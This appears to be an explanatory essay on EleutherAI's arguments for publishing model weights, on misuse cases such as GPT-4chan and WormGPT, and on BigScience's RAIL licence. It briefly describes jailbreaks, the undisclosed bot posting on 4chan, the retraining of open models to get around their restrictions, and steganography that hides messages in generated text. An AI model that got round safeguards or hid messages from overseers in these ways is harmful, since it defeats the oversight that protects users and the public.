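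Biderman came to a similar view of unpaid work. EleutherAI was teaching people skills that could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to use those skills for free. She had job offers from companies building language models but wanted to keep working on open-source AI, so she spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit institute. She also persuaded researchers to bring projects back to the server and helped contributors find funding to work on them part time.

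When EleutherAI announced the institute in March 2023, more than twenty regular contributors were already working full time. Biderman said a formal organisation could take on longer and more involved projects than a volunteer group, according to LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. She became executive director and head of research, with Curtis Huebner leading alignment and Shivanshu Purohit leading engineering. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists CoreWeave, Stability AI and Hugging Face among the funders. Leahy joined the board, as did Colin Raffel, an academic EleutherAI's members had met through BigScience.

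Forming the institute made it clearer who was responsible. It had managers who could tell an employee not to publish something, and a board to advise them. EleutherAI's staff list now also includes a head of policy and ethics. But when EleutherAI announced the change, it did not set out a procedure for approving releases, and it promised to keep the server open and its research public.

A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The offer was more than thirty times EleutherAI's annual budget of under $3 million. Biderman declined, even though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring away her staff at three or four times their pay. Investors would have expected a return, which is harder to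 earn from a model that anyone can download for free. Foundations kept asking her how they could be sure she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI", since OpenAI had also begun as a non-profit.

EleutherAI is smaller now than at the start of 2023, and it does more of its work with other institutions. It founded an AI evaluation coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, and it runs a programme on the safety of open-weight models with FAR.AI, a research non-profit. EleutherAI says it still makes little distinction on its server between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators, but it now asks people who are there to learn about AI research to mostly watch. In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote proudly of newcomers with no research experience who were leading projects within weeks. Such newcomers might now be better off starting at ML Collective.

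## EleutherAI's argument for publishing model weights

EleutherAI had promised CoreWeave the weights of a model it had not yet trained, so it planned to publish them unless it found a very good reason not to. Outsiders kept objecting that people might misuse the model. In mid-2021 the group replied on its blog with the essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which InfoQ (2021) attributed to Connor Leahy. He wrote that the members considered AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, and that they were "quite certain" releasing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society overall.

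Two years earlier Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 because he didn't want to set a bad example, so he had some explaining to do. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Some important safety research is impossible without the weights of a large model.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed everyone that making a simple model much bigger works.
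4. The most dangerous 1% of actors will probably do more than 99% of the harm, and nobody can stop well-funded actors from building their own models.
5. Keeping models secret does not protect society from machine-written deception. People have to study the attacks and develop defences.

If all of this is right, publishing the weights adds almost no harm, so even a modest benefit to research would justify it.

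Leahy wrote that the group would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters" (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because no one could know what it might be able to do. He seems to have meant the number as an illustration, and he didn't say what the group would do with a model ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

The number of parameters also proved a poor measure of what a model can do. In 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on much more text than usual. Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 despite being less than half its size.

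Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, called the public release of their model the most important contribution of their paper. They repeated much of Leahy's case and added two arguments:

6. A public model mostly helps researchers with little money or equipment, since the organisations pushing hardest to build more capable AI already have better models.
7. The people who want to keep language models from the public are not offering to stop using the models themselves, and companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do harm on a large scale.

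### What researchers did with the models

Leahy was thinking especially of interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. He also argued that some abilities appear only in large models, so small ones were not enough for researchers. A year later, Black and colleagues listed seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible.

In one of the seven papers, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the places where a model stores facts, first in GPT-2 and later in GPT-J as well. After finding a likely place, they altered the weights there, which nobody can do through a text interface, and the model began to write as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

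Another study, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, measured how much of their training text models can reproduce. They gave EleutherAI's models the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Larger models reproduced more, and all the models were more likely to reproduce passages repeated often in the Pile. GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the dataset. The finding is awkward for anyone who publishes a model trained on other people's writing, but the study was possible because EleutherAI had released its models and training data.

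Black and colleagues also described a study of GPT-J's arithmetic by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues. The model did much better on calculations that appeared often in the Pile than on rarer ones, so a good score on an arithmetic test may partly reflect what was in the training data. Black and colleagues expected the same to be true of GPT-3 and of Meta's FairSeq models. They couldn't check because neither OpenAI nor Meta had published its training data, though Meta had published the FairSeq weights.

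Carlini's and Razeghi's studies, which relied on the Pile, suggest that Leahy's first premise is correct but incomplete. Meng's experiment needed the weights, but these two depended just as much on the training data. EleutherAI had published its data, while most companies had not published theirs. A researcher could have done parts of both studies through an interface if the model's owner had also published the dataset and not charged too much for access.

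The price of access could limit what researchers were able to test. Earlier researchers had tested GPT-3 on a broad set of exam questions and found that showing it a few worked examples first didn't help. Black and colleagues found that examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models, and concluded that the earlier result was specific to GPT-3. But OpenAI charged for every use of GPT-3, and they could not afford to run it with worked examples themselves, so they had to rely on the earlier team's scores.

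The list of seven items slightly overstates EleutherAI's contribution. One item is an audit of datasets of captioned images. Another is a 2020 blog post about reading a model's intermediate guesses. It used GPT-2 and was written before EleutherAI had released a model, so the credit for making that work possible belongs to OpenAI.

Even if researchers need the weights, it also doesn't follow that everyone should have them. A developer could give them only to researchers who apply, as Rowan Zellers did at first with Grover. The best reply is that somebody then has to decide who counts as a researcher. OpenAI had turned away the Brown students, and many of EleutherAI's early members might not have qualified either. Biderman later made a similar point in a statement to the US Senate, saying the founders felt that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 had stifled research on its limitations and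 biases.

### Could everyone have built one anyway?

Much of EleutherAI's argument rests on the claim that withholding a model achieves very little. Leahy wrote that OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best before others replicated its work. As a rough check, the list below shows how long after June 2020, when OpenAI opened its interface to GPT-3, the main public models arrived. It includes OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 that Meta built and shared with researchers who applied.

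| Model | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 12 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Researchers who applied |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted its licence |

It therefore took the public more than four times as long as estimated to get a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-NeoX-20B took more than three times as long as estimated and was not really equivalent to GPT-3. In tests without worked examples, it answered 26% of trivia questions correctly, while the largest GPT-3 answered 41%.

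The comparison is slightly unfair to Leahy, who was writing about well-funded organisations that might not release their copies. He named six models to show that many of these organisations were catching up, but two of the models, from Nvidia and Microsoft, came out before GPT-3 and so could not be copies of it. Google's Switch Transformer followed in early 2021, but it uses only a small part of its network for each word, which makes its enormous parameter count hard to compare with GPT-3's. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of roughly GPT-3's size that spring, nearly a year after OpenAI's paper. So rich companies did catch up, but even they took longer than six months.

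EleutherAI itself never built a model as large as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* reported that the group aimed to do so, and that Leahy thought it could finish as early as August. In his essay, Leahy argued that if "a bunch of random volunteers" with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could, but the group hadn't built one when he wrote this. The largest model they ever trained together took 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. CoreWeave provided the chips, and most people don't have a company to supply them with that much hardware.

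Leahy's claim about the value of the GPT-3 paper was better supported. Training a large model involves choosing many settings in advance, and a bad choice can waste weeks of computing. Black and colleagues couldn't feasibly test different settings at full size, so they relied on OpenAI's paper for theirs, as well as for evidence that such a model was possible. They copied the amount of text that GPT-3 processed in each training step. For the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, they chose a value between those OpenAI had used for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models.

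That makes it plausible that publishing the paper did more to spread the technology than any later release of weights. But Leahy didn't explain how he arrived at the figure of 99%, which is probably best read as "nearly all".

His claim about the worst actors depends on who they are. A government that wants to flood another country with propaganda can pay for its own model or hire more propagandists. But *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, concludes that essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the money or knowledge to develop an advanced language model. Criminals have to adapt what companies and open-source developers have already made.

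If Leahy was right that a tiny group of actors causes nearly all the harm, and if that group consists of governments and other rich organisations, then ordinary criminals hardly matter. This could be true of something like election interference, but it seems less likely for fraud or harassment, where many people each do limited damage.

Leahy also told VentureBeat that convincing digital content was getting cheaper and would continue to do so "whether we release a model or not". He was right about the trend, but almost every developer can say the same about its own release, and if they all release their models for that reason, the technology spreads faster than any of them intended.

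### A year without a disaster

Leahy argued that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over the world. This is reasonable evidence about the risk of a takeover. GPT-3 struggled with three-digit multiplication and was not capable of outwitting humanity, and there has been no reason since to think otherwise.

GPT-3's first year is weaker evidence about people using it to do harm, because OpenAI was supervising its customers and could cut off any who abused the model. Publishing a model's weights, as EleutherAI proposed, would remove that supervision.

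Leahy answered that supervision gave a false sense of security, and quoted a slogan from computer security, "security through obscurity is not security". Engineers assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and try to make it safe anyway. Openness helps with ordinary software, because someone who finds a flaw can report it and the maker can release a fix. The weakness Leahy had in mind, people's tendency to believe what they read, is much harder to fix.

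He also called language models "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had banned Photoshop to stop people faking photographs. The analogy is helpful up to a point, but a forger using Photoshop still has to make each picture, whereas a language model can write thousands of messages unattended.

Leahy complained, fairly, that companies could put a model behind a paid interface, give up little, and take credit for protecting the public. Troll farms were also cheap to run, and social media algorithms spread disinformation much more effectively than GPT-3 did. These were good reasons to worry about other problems as well, but they don't show that giving everyone the weights was harmless.

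Black and colleagues' charge of hypocrisy has a similar problem. They wrote that opponents of release were happy to use language models themselves and only wanted to stop other people from using them, a position they didn't think anyone should take seriously. But OpenAI was selling other people access to GPT-3. It objected to use that it couldn't supervise, and a company can consistently sell supervised access to a model while withholding the weights.

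EleutherAI may well be right that a government or large company is more likely to do serious harm than a random individual. But publishing the weights gives individuals a tool without taking it away from governments and companies. The better argument, which again rests on the value of research, is that outsiders with their own models can find problems that companies would prefer to ignore.

### GPT-4chan

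The best-documented misuse of GPT-J is a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber known for explaining papers, released a video about it on 3 June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous website 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynistic views. The posts came from an existing public dataset, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Kilcher called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet".

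Kilcher then had bots use the model to post on /pol/ without telling anyone. Fortune (2022) reported that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10% of everything on the board. Users started threads to work out who was behind them, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Blank posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't attach a picture. After Kilcher turned the bots off, users still accused each other of being bots.

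Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. In a discussion on the model's page, the user KCramer told him in *Decision to Post* that he was responsible for the 30,000 posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, pointed out that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed unsuspecting people, including teenagers, to so much hateful text. She suggested giving the model only to researchers who applied, as medical researchers do with sensitive data.

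Kilcher asked her for a concrete example of harm that people could do with his model but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This is a sensible question about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. The Gradient's article reasonably answered that someone who wanted a bot to harass people would otherwise have to find suitable data and fine-tune a model, and Kilcher had done that work for them. The whole project had taken him roughly three months.

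He also claimed that GPT-4chan had some scientific value because it scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, all three scored worse than random guessing. Training on 4chan had probably removed some of the misconceptions the model had learned and made its answers more random. The Gradient's article noted that training the model on random strings of letters should have raised the score further.

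The posts themselves probably did limited harm, given where they appeared. Kilcher called the stunt a prank and said that bots and vile language were normal on /pol/. But Leahy's argument about well-funded actors who could build their own model doesn't cover Kilcher, who almost certainly couldn't have trained GPT-J from scratch and needed somebody to release it. Kilcher also defended GPT-4chan on the grounds that GPT-J was already out, much as Leahy had partly justified releasing a copy of GPT-3 a year earlier by saying that the technology was already out.

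### Did WormGPT run on GPT-J?

The evidence in the other well-known case is much less clear. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker was selling to criminals as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. In the report, which appeared as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), SlashNext described a test in which the chatbot wrote a persuasive email urging an account manager to pay a fake invoice. SlashNext also said that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, but did not explain how it knew.

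The claim that WormGPT used GPT-J seems to have come from its seller. WormGPT's developer, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but declined to discuss the source of the models behind it. He said it had about 200 paying customers and was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Stella Biderman disputed the GPT-J claim in 2026.

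Independent researchers have not been able to confirm which model WormGPT used. Lin, Liao and colleagues paid for it while researching *Malla* (2024), a study of 212 malicious services and projects built on language models, but never received access. Other buyers complained of the same thing on criminal forums. The researchers traced $28,325 in payments to the seller between July and September 2023, but they had no working copy to test. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) lists WormGPT among services that "claim to use GPT-J-6B", and there is little evidence beyond that claim.

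The claim is believable because GPT-J was free and had no built-in refusals to remove, and a programmer could have fine-tuned it for this purpose. But the only person who certainly knew whether the claim was true was selling a product to criminals, and some of his customers said he had cheated them.

Lin and colleagues identified the models behind four of the other services in the study, and all four were using OpenAI's models through its interface. Keeping the weights private had not stopped criminals from using the models, but it did let OpenAI switch them off. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working. OpenAI was only retiring old products, but nobody could, even deliberately, have shut down a service running its own copy of GPT-J by withdrawing the model.

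Tools like WormGPT show little sign so far of having transformed crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* draws on forum discussions up to July 2026 and finds a lot of talk about criminal AI products but very little successful use of them. More worryingly, the study also cites research showing that communities that share CSAM are retraining open models to suit their purposes and get around restrictions.

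### Objections, and what the members said

Some people worried less that EleutherAI's models would be misused than that they would speed up AI development. Safety researchers could learn from a public model, but so could the larger and better-funded group trying to build more powerful ones. Black and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought it was small, because the leading companies already had stronger models and had learned the most important lesson, that scaling up works, from GPT-3. By their count, GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth-largest language model of its type.

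This argument is convincing for the weights, since Google and OpenAI would probably have learned little from a model weaker than their own. But EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, did help a company build a large model. The Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained its large commercial model, Jurassic-1, on the Pile. AI21 did not release the weights.

A second worry is that nobody can take back a release, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would probably have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked. Hugging Face at first left the model up, with warnings and without the tool for trying it in a browser. After more complaints, it rushed out a feature that limited who could download the model, and then removed all access. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times,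 and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

Leahy never answered this objection directly, but his view that others would soon have the same technology implies that recalling a model would achieve little. That is a decent reply if the model proves about as harmful as expected. It doesn't help much if someone discovers a dangerous use two years later, when a developer would most want to recall the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers share a model more or less widely depending on how safe they can show it to be. EleutherAI had in a way already accepted this principle when it ruled out releasing a quadrillion-parameter model, but it had no procedure for deciding how widely to share a given model.

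Buck Shlegeris had won Leahy over in 2019 with the argument that a release sets an example, but Leahy didn't return to it in the 2021 essay. By then he evidently thought that the research mattered more than a habit of caution, and perhaps that the habit had never spread beyond a few companies.

Black and colleagues wrote that their case for releasing their model depended "crucially on the particular circumstances", and that anyone else with a powerful model should think carefully about what to publish, how and when. This caveat is in the paper's appendix, and probably few people who downloaded the model read it.

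### Leahy's later position

Leahy's views changed considerably. In *When hackers take on AI*, an Open Source Initiative interview about EleutherAI, he still emphasised wider access for people who could do valuable research. He encouraged young researchers to go into interpretability and safety, where he saw a "massive orchard" of low-hanging fruit, and discussed how hackers could help reduce the risks without slowing technological progress.

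In March 2023, the month EleutherAI announced its institute, its co-founder Connor Leahy signed an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. In 2024 he co-wrote *The Compendium*, which argues that the race to build AI that surpasses human abilities could lead to human extinction. He has also campaigned for governments to limit the computing power companies may use to train a model.

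Leahy's views changed less than it seems. In 2021 he already thought that a much larger version of GPT-3 might be dangerously powerful, and he wanted people to study the existing models before that happened. He could still believe that releasing GPT-J was right and that releasing, or even building, a far more capable model would be wrong.

His views on whether anyone can stop it are harder to reconcile. The 2021 essay called it "futile" to try to keep the technology from bad actors, because anyone with enough money could build it. A legal limit on computing power makes sense only if governments can prevent rich organisations from building it. One possible answer is that a law backed by inspections is much stronger than one company's decision to keep a file private, and that large stocks of advanced chips are easier to find than a copied file. If that is right, the spread of these models was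 not quite as inevitable as EleutherAI had supposed.

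## BigScience's licence with limits on use

BigScience's members also meant to publish their model's weights, but they wanted to restrict how people used them. They wrote a licence that lets anyone download BLOOM, change it and sell the result, but forbids thirteen kinds of use. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted the licence for their own model, and by early 2024 about a quarter of the licensed models on Hugging Face had a licence of this type. There seems to be no public record of a developer suing to enforce one.

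### From a charter to a licence

BigScience's members first agreed on an ethical charter. It separated values that matter in themselves, such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility, from the means of achieving them, such as involving lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. Participants contributed their opinions, then experts in law and applied ethics revised the text. The group borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony between different parties. It did not expect everyone to hold the same values, and any member had the right to object to parts of the charter.

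The charter settled little about the release. Members promised to publish the model "on an open basis" while taking the risks into account, and admitted that they could not predict every use of it. They left the details to the licence and the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and intended uses. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explained in *Social Context of LLMs* that writing the card helped them decide which uses to prohibit, because they had to work through the ways people might misuse the model or use it for tasks it wasn't suited to. They also drew on the opinions of participants from different fields and on the European Union's draft AI Act.

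The licence clearly drew on the draft law. The draft would have banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children, to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, and BigScience copied that ban almost word for word. The draft also listed areas where AI was risky but allowed under certain conditions, including policing, immigration and the courts. BigScience had no inspectors to check whether a police force was meeting any conditions, and it banned such uses of BLOOM outright, which made the licence stricter than the draft law.

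### Why not Apache or gated access?

BigScience published its code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. For the weights, it modified those terms and added the restrictions on use. The drafters explained, in a description in the OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, that they did this because an open licence does not by itself make people use a model responsibly.

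Gated access would have given BigScience more control, but Jernite and colleagues wanted speakers of BLOOM's many languages to be able to examine the model wherever they lived and whoever they worked for.

The members first considered a non-commercial licence. They dropped it because they found commercial use hard to define, and because whether someone made money often had little to do with whether they did harm. For example, people can use a free program to harass others.

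*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had already proposed that developers write restrictions on particular uses into their licences, to make responsible use legally enforceable. Danish Contractor, one of its authors, also worked on BigScience's licence. BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May, when BLOOM was still in training, and released the model in July. The drafters therefore had to choose the restrictions before anyone could test the finished model.

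### What users may and may not do

The licence gives everyone a free, worldwide and permanent right to copy, alter and distribute BLOOM. A company may charge for the model, run it as an online service, or fine-tune it and keep the new weights private.

The full list of forbidden uses, which AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces, begins with anything illegal. It also includes:

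- publishing text without making clear that a machine wrote it
- giving medical advice and interpreting medical results
- making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights
- producing information for the police, courts or immigration authorities, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud.

Some of the forbidden uses, like harassment, are harmful however good the model is. BigScience forbade others, like interpreting medical results, partly because of BLOOM's technical limits. A language model can explain a blood test fluently but incorrectly, and the patient may not be able to tell.

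Anyone who distributes BLOOM must give the recipient a copy of the licence and make its restrictions an enforceable part of any contract that covers the model. The same duty applies to altered versions and to online services. The drafters also counted any model trained to imitate BLOOM's answers as a version of BLOOM, so that nobody could avoid the duty by training one. Distributors can otherwise set their own terms.

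The arrangement resembles copyleft, a rule in some software licences that anyone who distributes a changed program must share it on the same terms. BigScience's rule is narrower because distributors must pass on the prohibitions but need not publish their changes.

BigScience claims no rights in the text people produce with BLOOM. Users are responsible for that text and may not use it in ways the licence forbids. But someone who finds the text on a website hasn't agreed to the licence and probably doesn't know it exists.

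BigScience can try to sue users who break the licence's rules. The right to copy the model depends on obeying the conditions, so anyone who ignores them may be infringing copyright or breaking a contract. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict the model remotely, update it or change its output, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar called this in some ways the most radical clause, since it would let an outsider control a company's running systems. The clause has very little effect on downloaded models, because BigScience cannot access them.

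### Selling BLOOM to hospitals and police

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM on hospital records to make a program that explains blood test results, then sells it to a distributor, who resells it to clinics. The company may download the weights, fine-tune them and charge money. It must mark the files it changed, keep the copyright notices, include the licence and write the restrictions into its contract with the distributor, who must do the same for the clinics. Those restrictions would forbid the clinics to use the program to explain blood test results, its only function, even under a doctor's supervision.

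The company would be safer selling a program that translates appointment letters, as long as each letter stated that a machine had translated it.

Anyone with a forbidden but harmless use could also ask for permission. When BigScience later published a general version of the licence, its drafters advised such users to contact the licensor, meaning whoever had licensed the model. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity, so it is not clear who could grant permission.

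Suppose the company sells a general document-sorting program, and a police force uses it to identify likely fraudsters from seized emails. If everyone has passed on the restrictions, the police have broken their contract with the distributor. The distributor could sue, but few businesses want to sue a customer for using their product. If the distributor left the restrictions out, the police never agreed to them, and the distributor is in breach instead. A person whom the program wrongly identifies as a fraudster has no contract with anyone involved, and may never learn that the police used BLOOM.

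### A version for any model

After the release, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute BLOOM. They were, but the name "Responsible AI License" didn't make that clear. Meta's licence for OPT-175B had similar restrictions but allowed only research. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that a separate name was needed for licences that allow free use and redistribution as long as the restrictions stay attached. The drafters chose "Open RAIL", with an "M" for "model". The general version, released in August 2022, was almost the same as BLOOM's licence, but developers could use it for any model, including image generators.

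Stable Diffusion came out that month under an adaptation of the BLOOM licence called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Its release probably did more to spread the restrictions than BLOOM did, because many people fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and were supposed to keep the restrictions on their own versions.

### Broad and vague clauses

BigScience invited criticism in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread on Hugging Face. A researcher posting as murawaki, who worked on linguistic steganography, objected to the rule about disclosing machine-written text. Linguistic steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking text so that a censor doesn't notice it. A language model can generate many natural ways to phrase a sentence, and the choice between them carries the message. The method fails if a label draws attention to the text. Murawaki feared that the rule would threaten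 the whole field if it became common. BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the problem.

The rule applies to text "in any context", though the drafters were presumably thinking of bots that pose as people. Taken literally, it would cover someone who used BLOOM to finish a birthday message.

Sonar's lawyer complained more generally that BigScience had tried to cover too much in about a page. Laws on similar subjects, such as crime and dangerous products, often run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more of court decisions to explain them. A list as short as BigScience's is likely to forbid some harmless things and miss some harmful ones. It is easier to read, which helps because most users are not lawyers, but they still can't be sure what it means.

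### Who could sue?

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) pointed out that a distributor has to make the restrictions enforceable but may not have to enforce them. He imagined a company improving one of BigScience's models and somebody using the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the general licence whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

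Mitchell found the existing text "more acknowledgment than battle cry". He thought a stronger licence would require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developers, and would let victims sue.

There may also be no copyright in the weights to license. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so without a copyright, nobody needs permission. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that this is probably true under US law, because weights are largely functional. BigScience could reply that downloading the model creates a contract, but some American courts will not enforce a contract against copying something that copyright doesn't protect. BLOOM's licence doesn't specify which country's law applies, so another court might decide differently.

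Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an order to enforce such terms, though some companies had suspended accounts. They thought Stable Diffusion would have made a perfect test case. Its licence forbids harassment, and many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but sued under California law rather than a developer's licence.

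The licence might have done little to stop GPT-4chan. If Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned BLOOM instead of GPT-J, he would have broken the licence's rule about disclosing machine-written text. But to enforce the rule, somebody would have had to notice the breach, work out who was entitled to sue and persuade a court to act, and by then he would probably have turned the bots off.

Sonar's lawyer expected the licence to work better on hospitals and makers of medical devices than on serial harassers, who don't read licences. Hospitals and device makers employ people to check that they are following the rules, and would rather not test a licence's validity in court. The lawyer suggested leaving criminals to the criminal law, and perhaps requiring companies to disclose what they do with a model so that regulators could decide whether to intervene.

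### Do people pass the restrictions on?

The requirement to pass on the restrictions is the easiest part of the licence for an outsider to check. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at software projects that used popular models from Hugging Face. Of the projects using models with a licence written specifically for machine learning, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind. Most used a permissive licence, which allows almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice.

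This figure probably overstates the number of breaches. It covers many machine learning licences, not only BigScience's, and some projects may contain only a line of code that downloads the model, in which case their developers may not be distributing it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also counts a dropped RAIL licence as a conflict, but treats such conflicts as warning signs rather than proof of a violation. Still, BigScience relied on each distributor to inform the next user, and 0.4% is a very poor result even if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

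People are careless with simpler licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively licensed models in its sample lacked the full licence text, which developers are supposed to include. People may be ignoring BigScience's restrictions out of habit, not because they object to them. Leaving out the text usually does little damage when a licence allows nearly everything, but it matters more when the text is the only way a user would learn that the licence forbids using the model to predict crimes.

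### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field of use such as medicine. BLOOM's licence restricts use, so it isn't open source, even though people can freely download the model.

The rule exists partly because developers often combine work from dozens of projects, and it would be a nuisance if each came with its own list of forbidden uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) supports such restrictions but accepts that they can cause trouble. A developer who combines models with different lists will probably have to obey the stricter one. Software under the GPL, a popular copyleft licence, may be impossible to combine with an OpenRAIL model, because the GPL doesn't let people add restrictions.

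The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, objects on principle to limits on how people may use software. In April 2026 it called RAIL licences "nonfree and unethical" and argued that people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose any such limit, according to wxie's summary in *RAIL* (2026). This argument makes sense if users' freedom matters most, but BigScience was at least as worried about people who never use the model, such as an asylum seeker whose application an official feeds into it. The Foundation's rule does not protect them, though the law might.

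Henderson and Lemley would also rather leave the decision to the law. They worry that private restrictions discourage honest research and give developers control over something they may not own.

### A licence as a statement of norms

Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face who worked on the licence, thinks the critics expect the wrong thing from it. In *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), he argued that a licence is a way for developers to tell people how they should behave. Most developers respect the GPL without anyone taking them to court, because its terms have become customs, and he hoped the same would happen with restrictions on AI. He wrote that enforcing the restrictions was something a developer could do but was "not a duty", whereas an ordinary open-source licence would have given the developer no say in how the model was used.

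The RAIL Initiative added that the restrictions could deter people even if nobody had enforced them yet, because someone still could. This is plausible for a hospital with a legal department. But the person most visibly deterred in BigScience's thread was a researcher trying to help people evade censorship, whom BigScience presumably did not want to stop.

The comparison with the GPL is also too generous to RAIL licences. Some organisations go to court over the GPL, and Mitchell described one such case, which the Software Freedom Conservancy brought against the television maker Vizio. No similar organisation has sued over a RAIL licence.

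Norms spread among developers. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found similar rules against harassment in BigScience's licence and in the terms for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers very open models with a licence that rules out unethical uses. It is much harder to tell whether the people using the models behave any differently. McDuff and colleagues say that developers badly need tools to track this, and that smaller groups may have no way to find out how others use their models.

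### How common the licences became

Hugging Face lets people label a model with its licence, so researchers can count how many developers chose one with use restrictions. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) and the two studies by McDuff and colleagues reached these figures:

| Date | Share of licensed models | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 0.5% | Open Future |
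| January 2023 | 7% | Open Future |
| January 2024 | 24% | McDuff and colleagues |
| 2025 | 12.1% | McDuff and colleagues |

McDuff and colleagues' own figure for January 2023 was 10%, so the exact numbers depend on the method, but the rise was steep. By January 2024, 41,700 models had a RAIL licence. Image generators were the most common type among them, mainly because of Stable Diffusion. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

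The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. All four wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. One said licensing was "not our expertise", which helps explain why a ready-made text was popular. The interviews can't explain why most developers chose something else.

The share then halved by 2025, although the number of models with such licences kept growing. The fall was probably steeper than the table suggests, because the later study also counted companies' own licences with use restrictions. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5% of licensed models.

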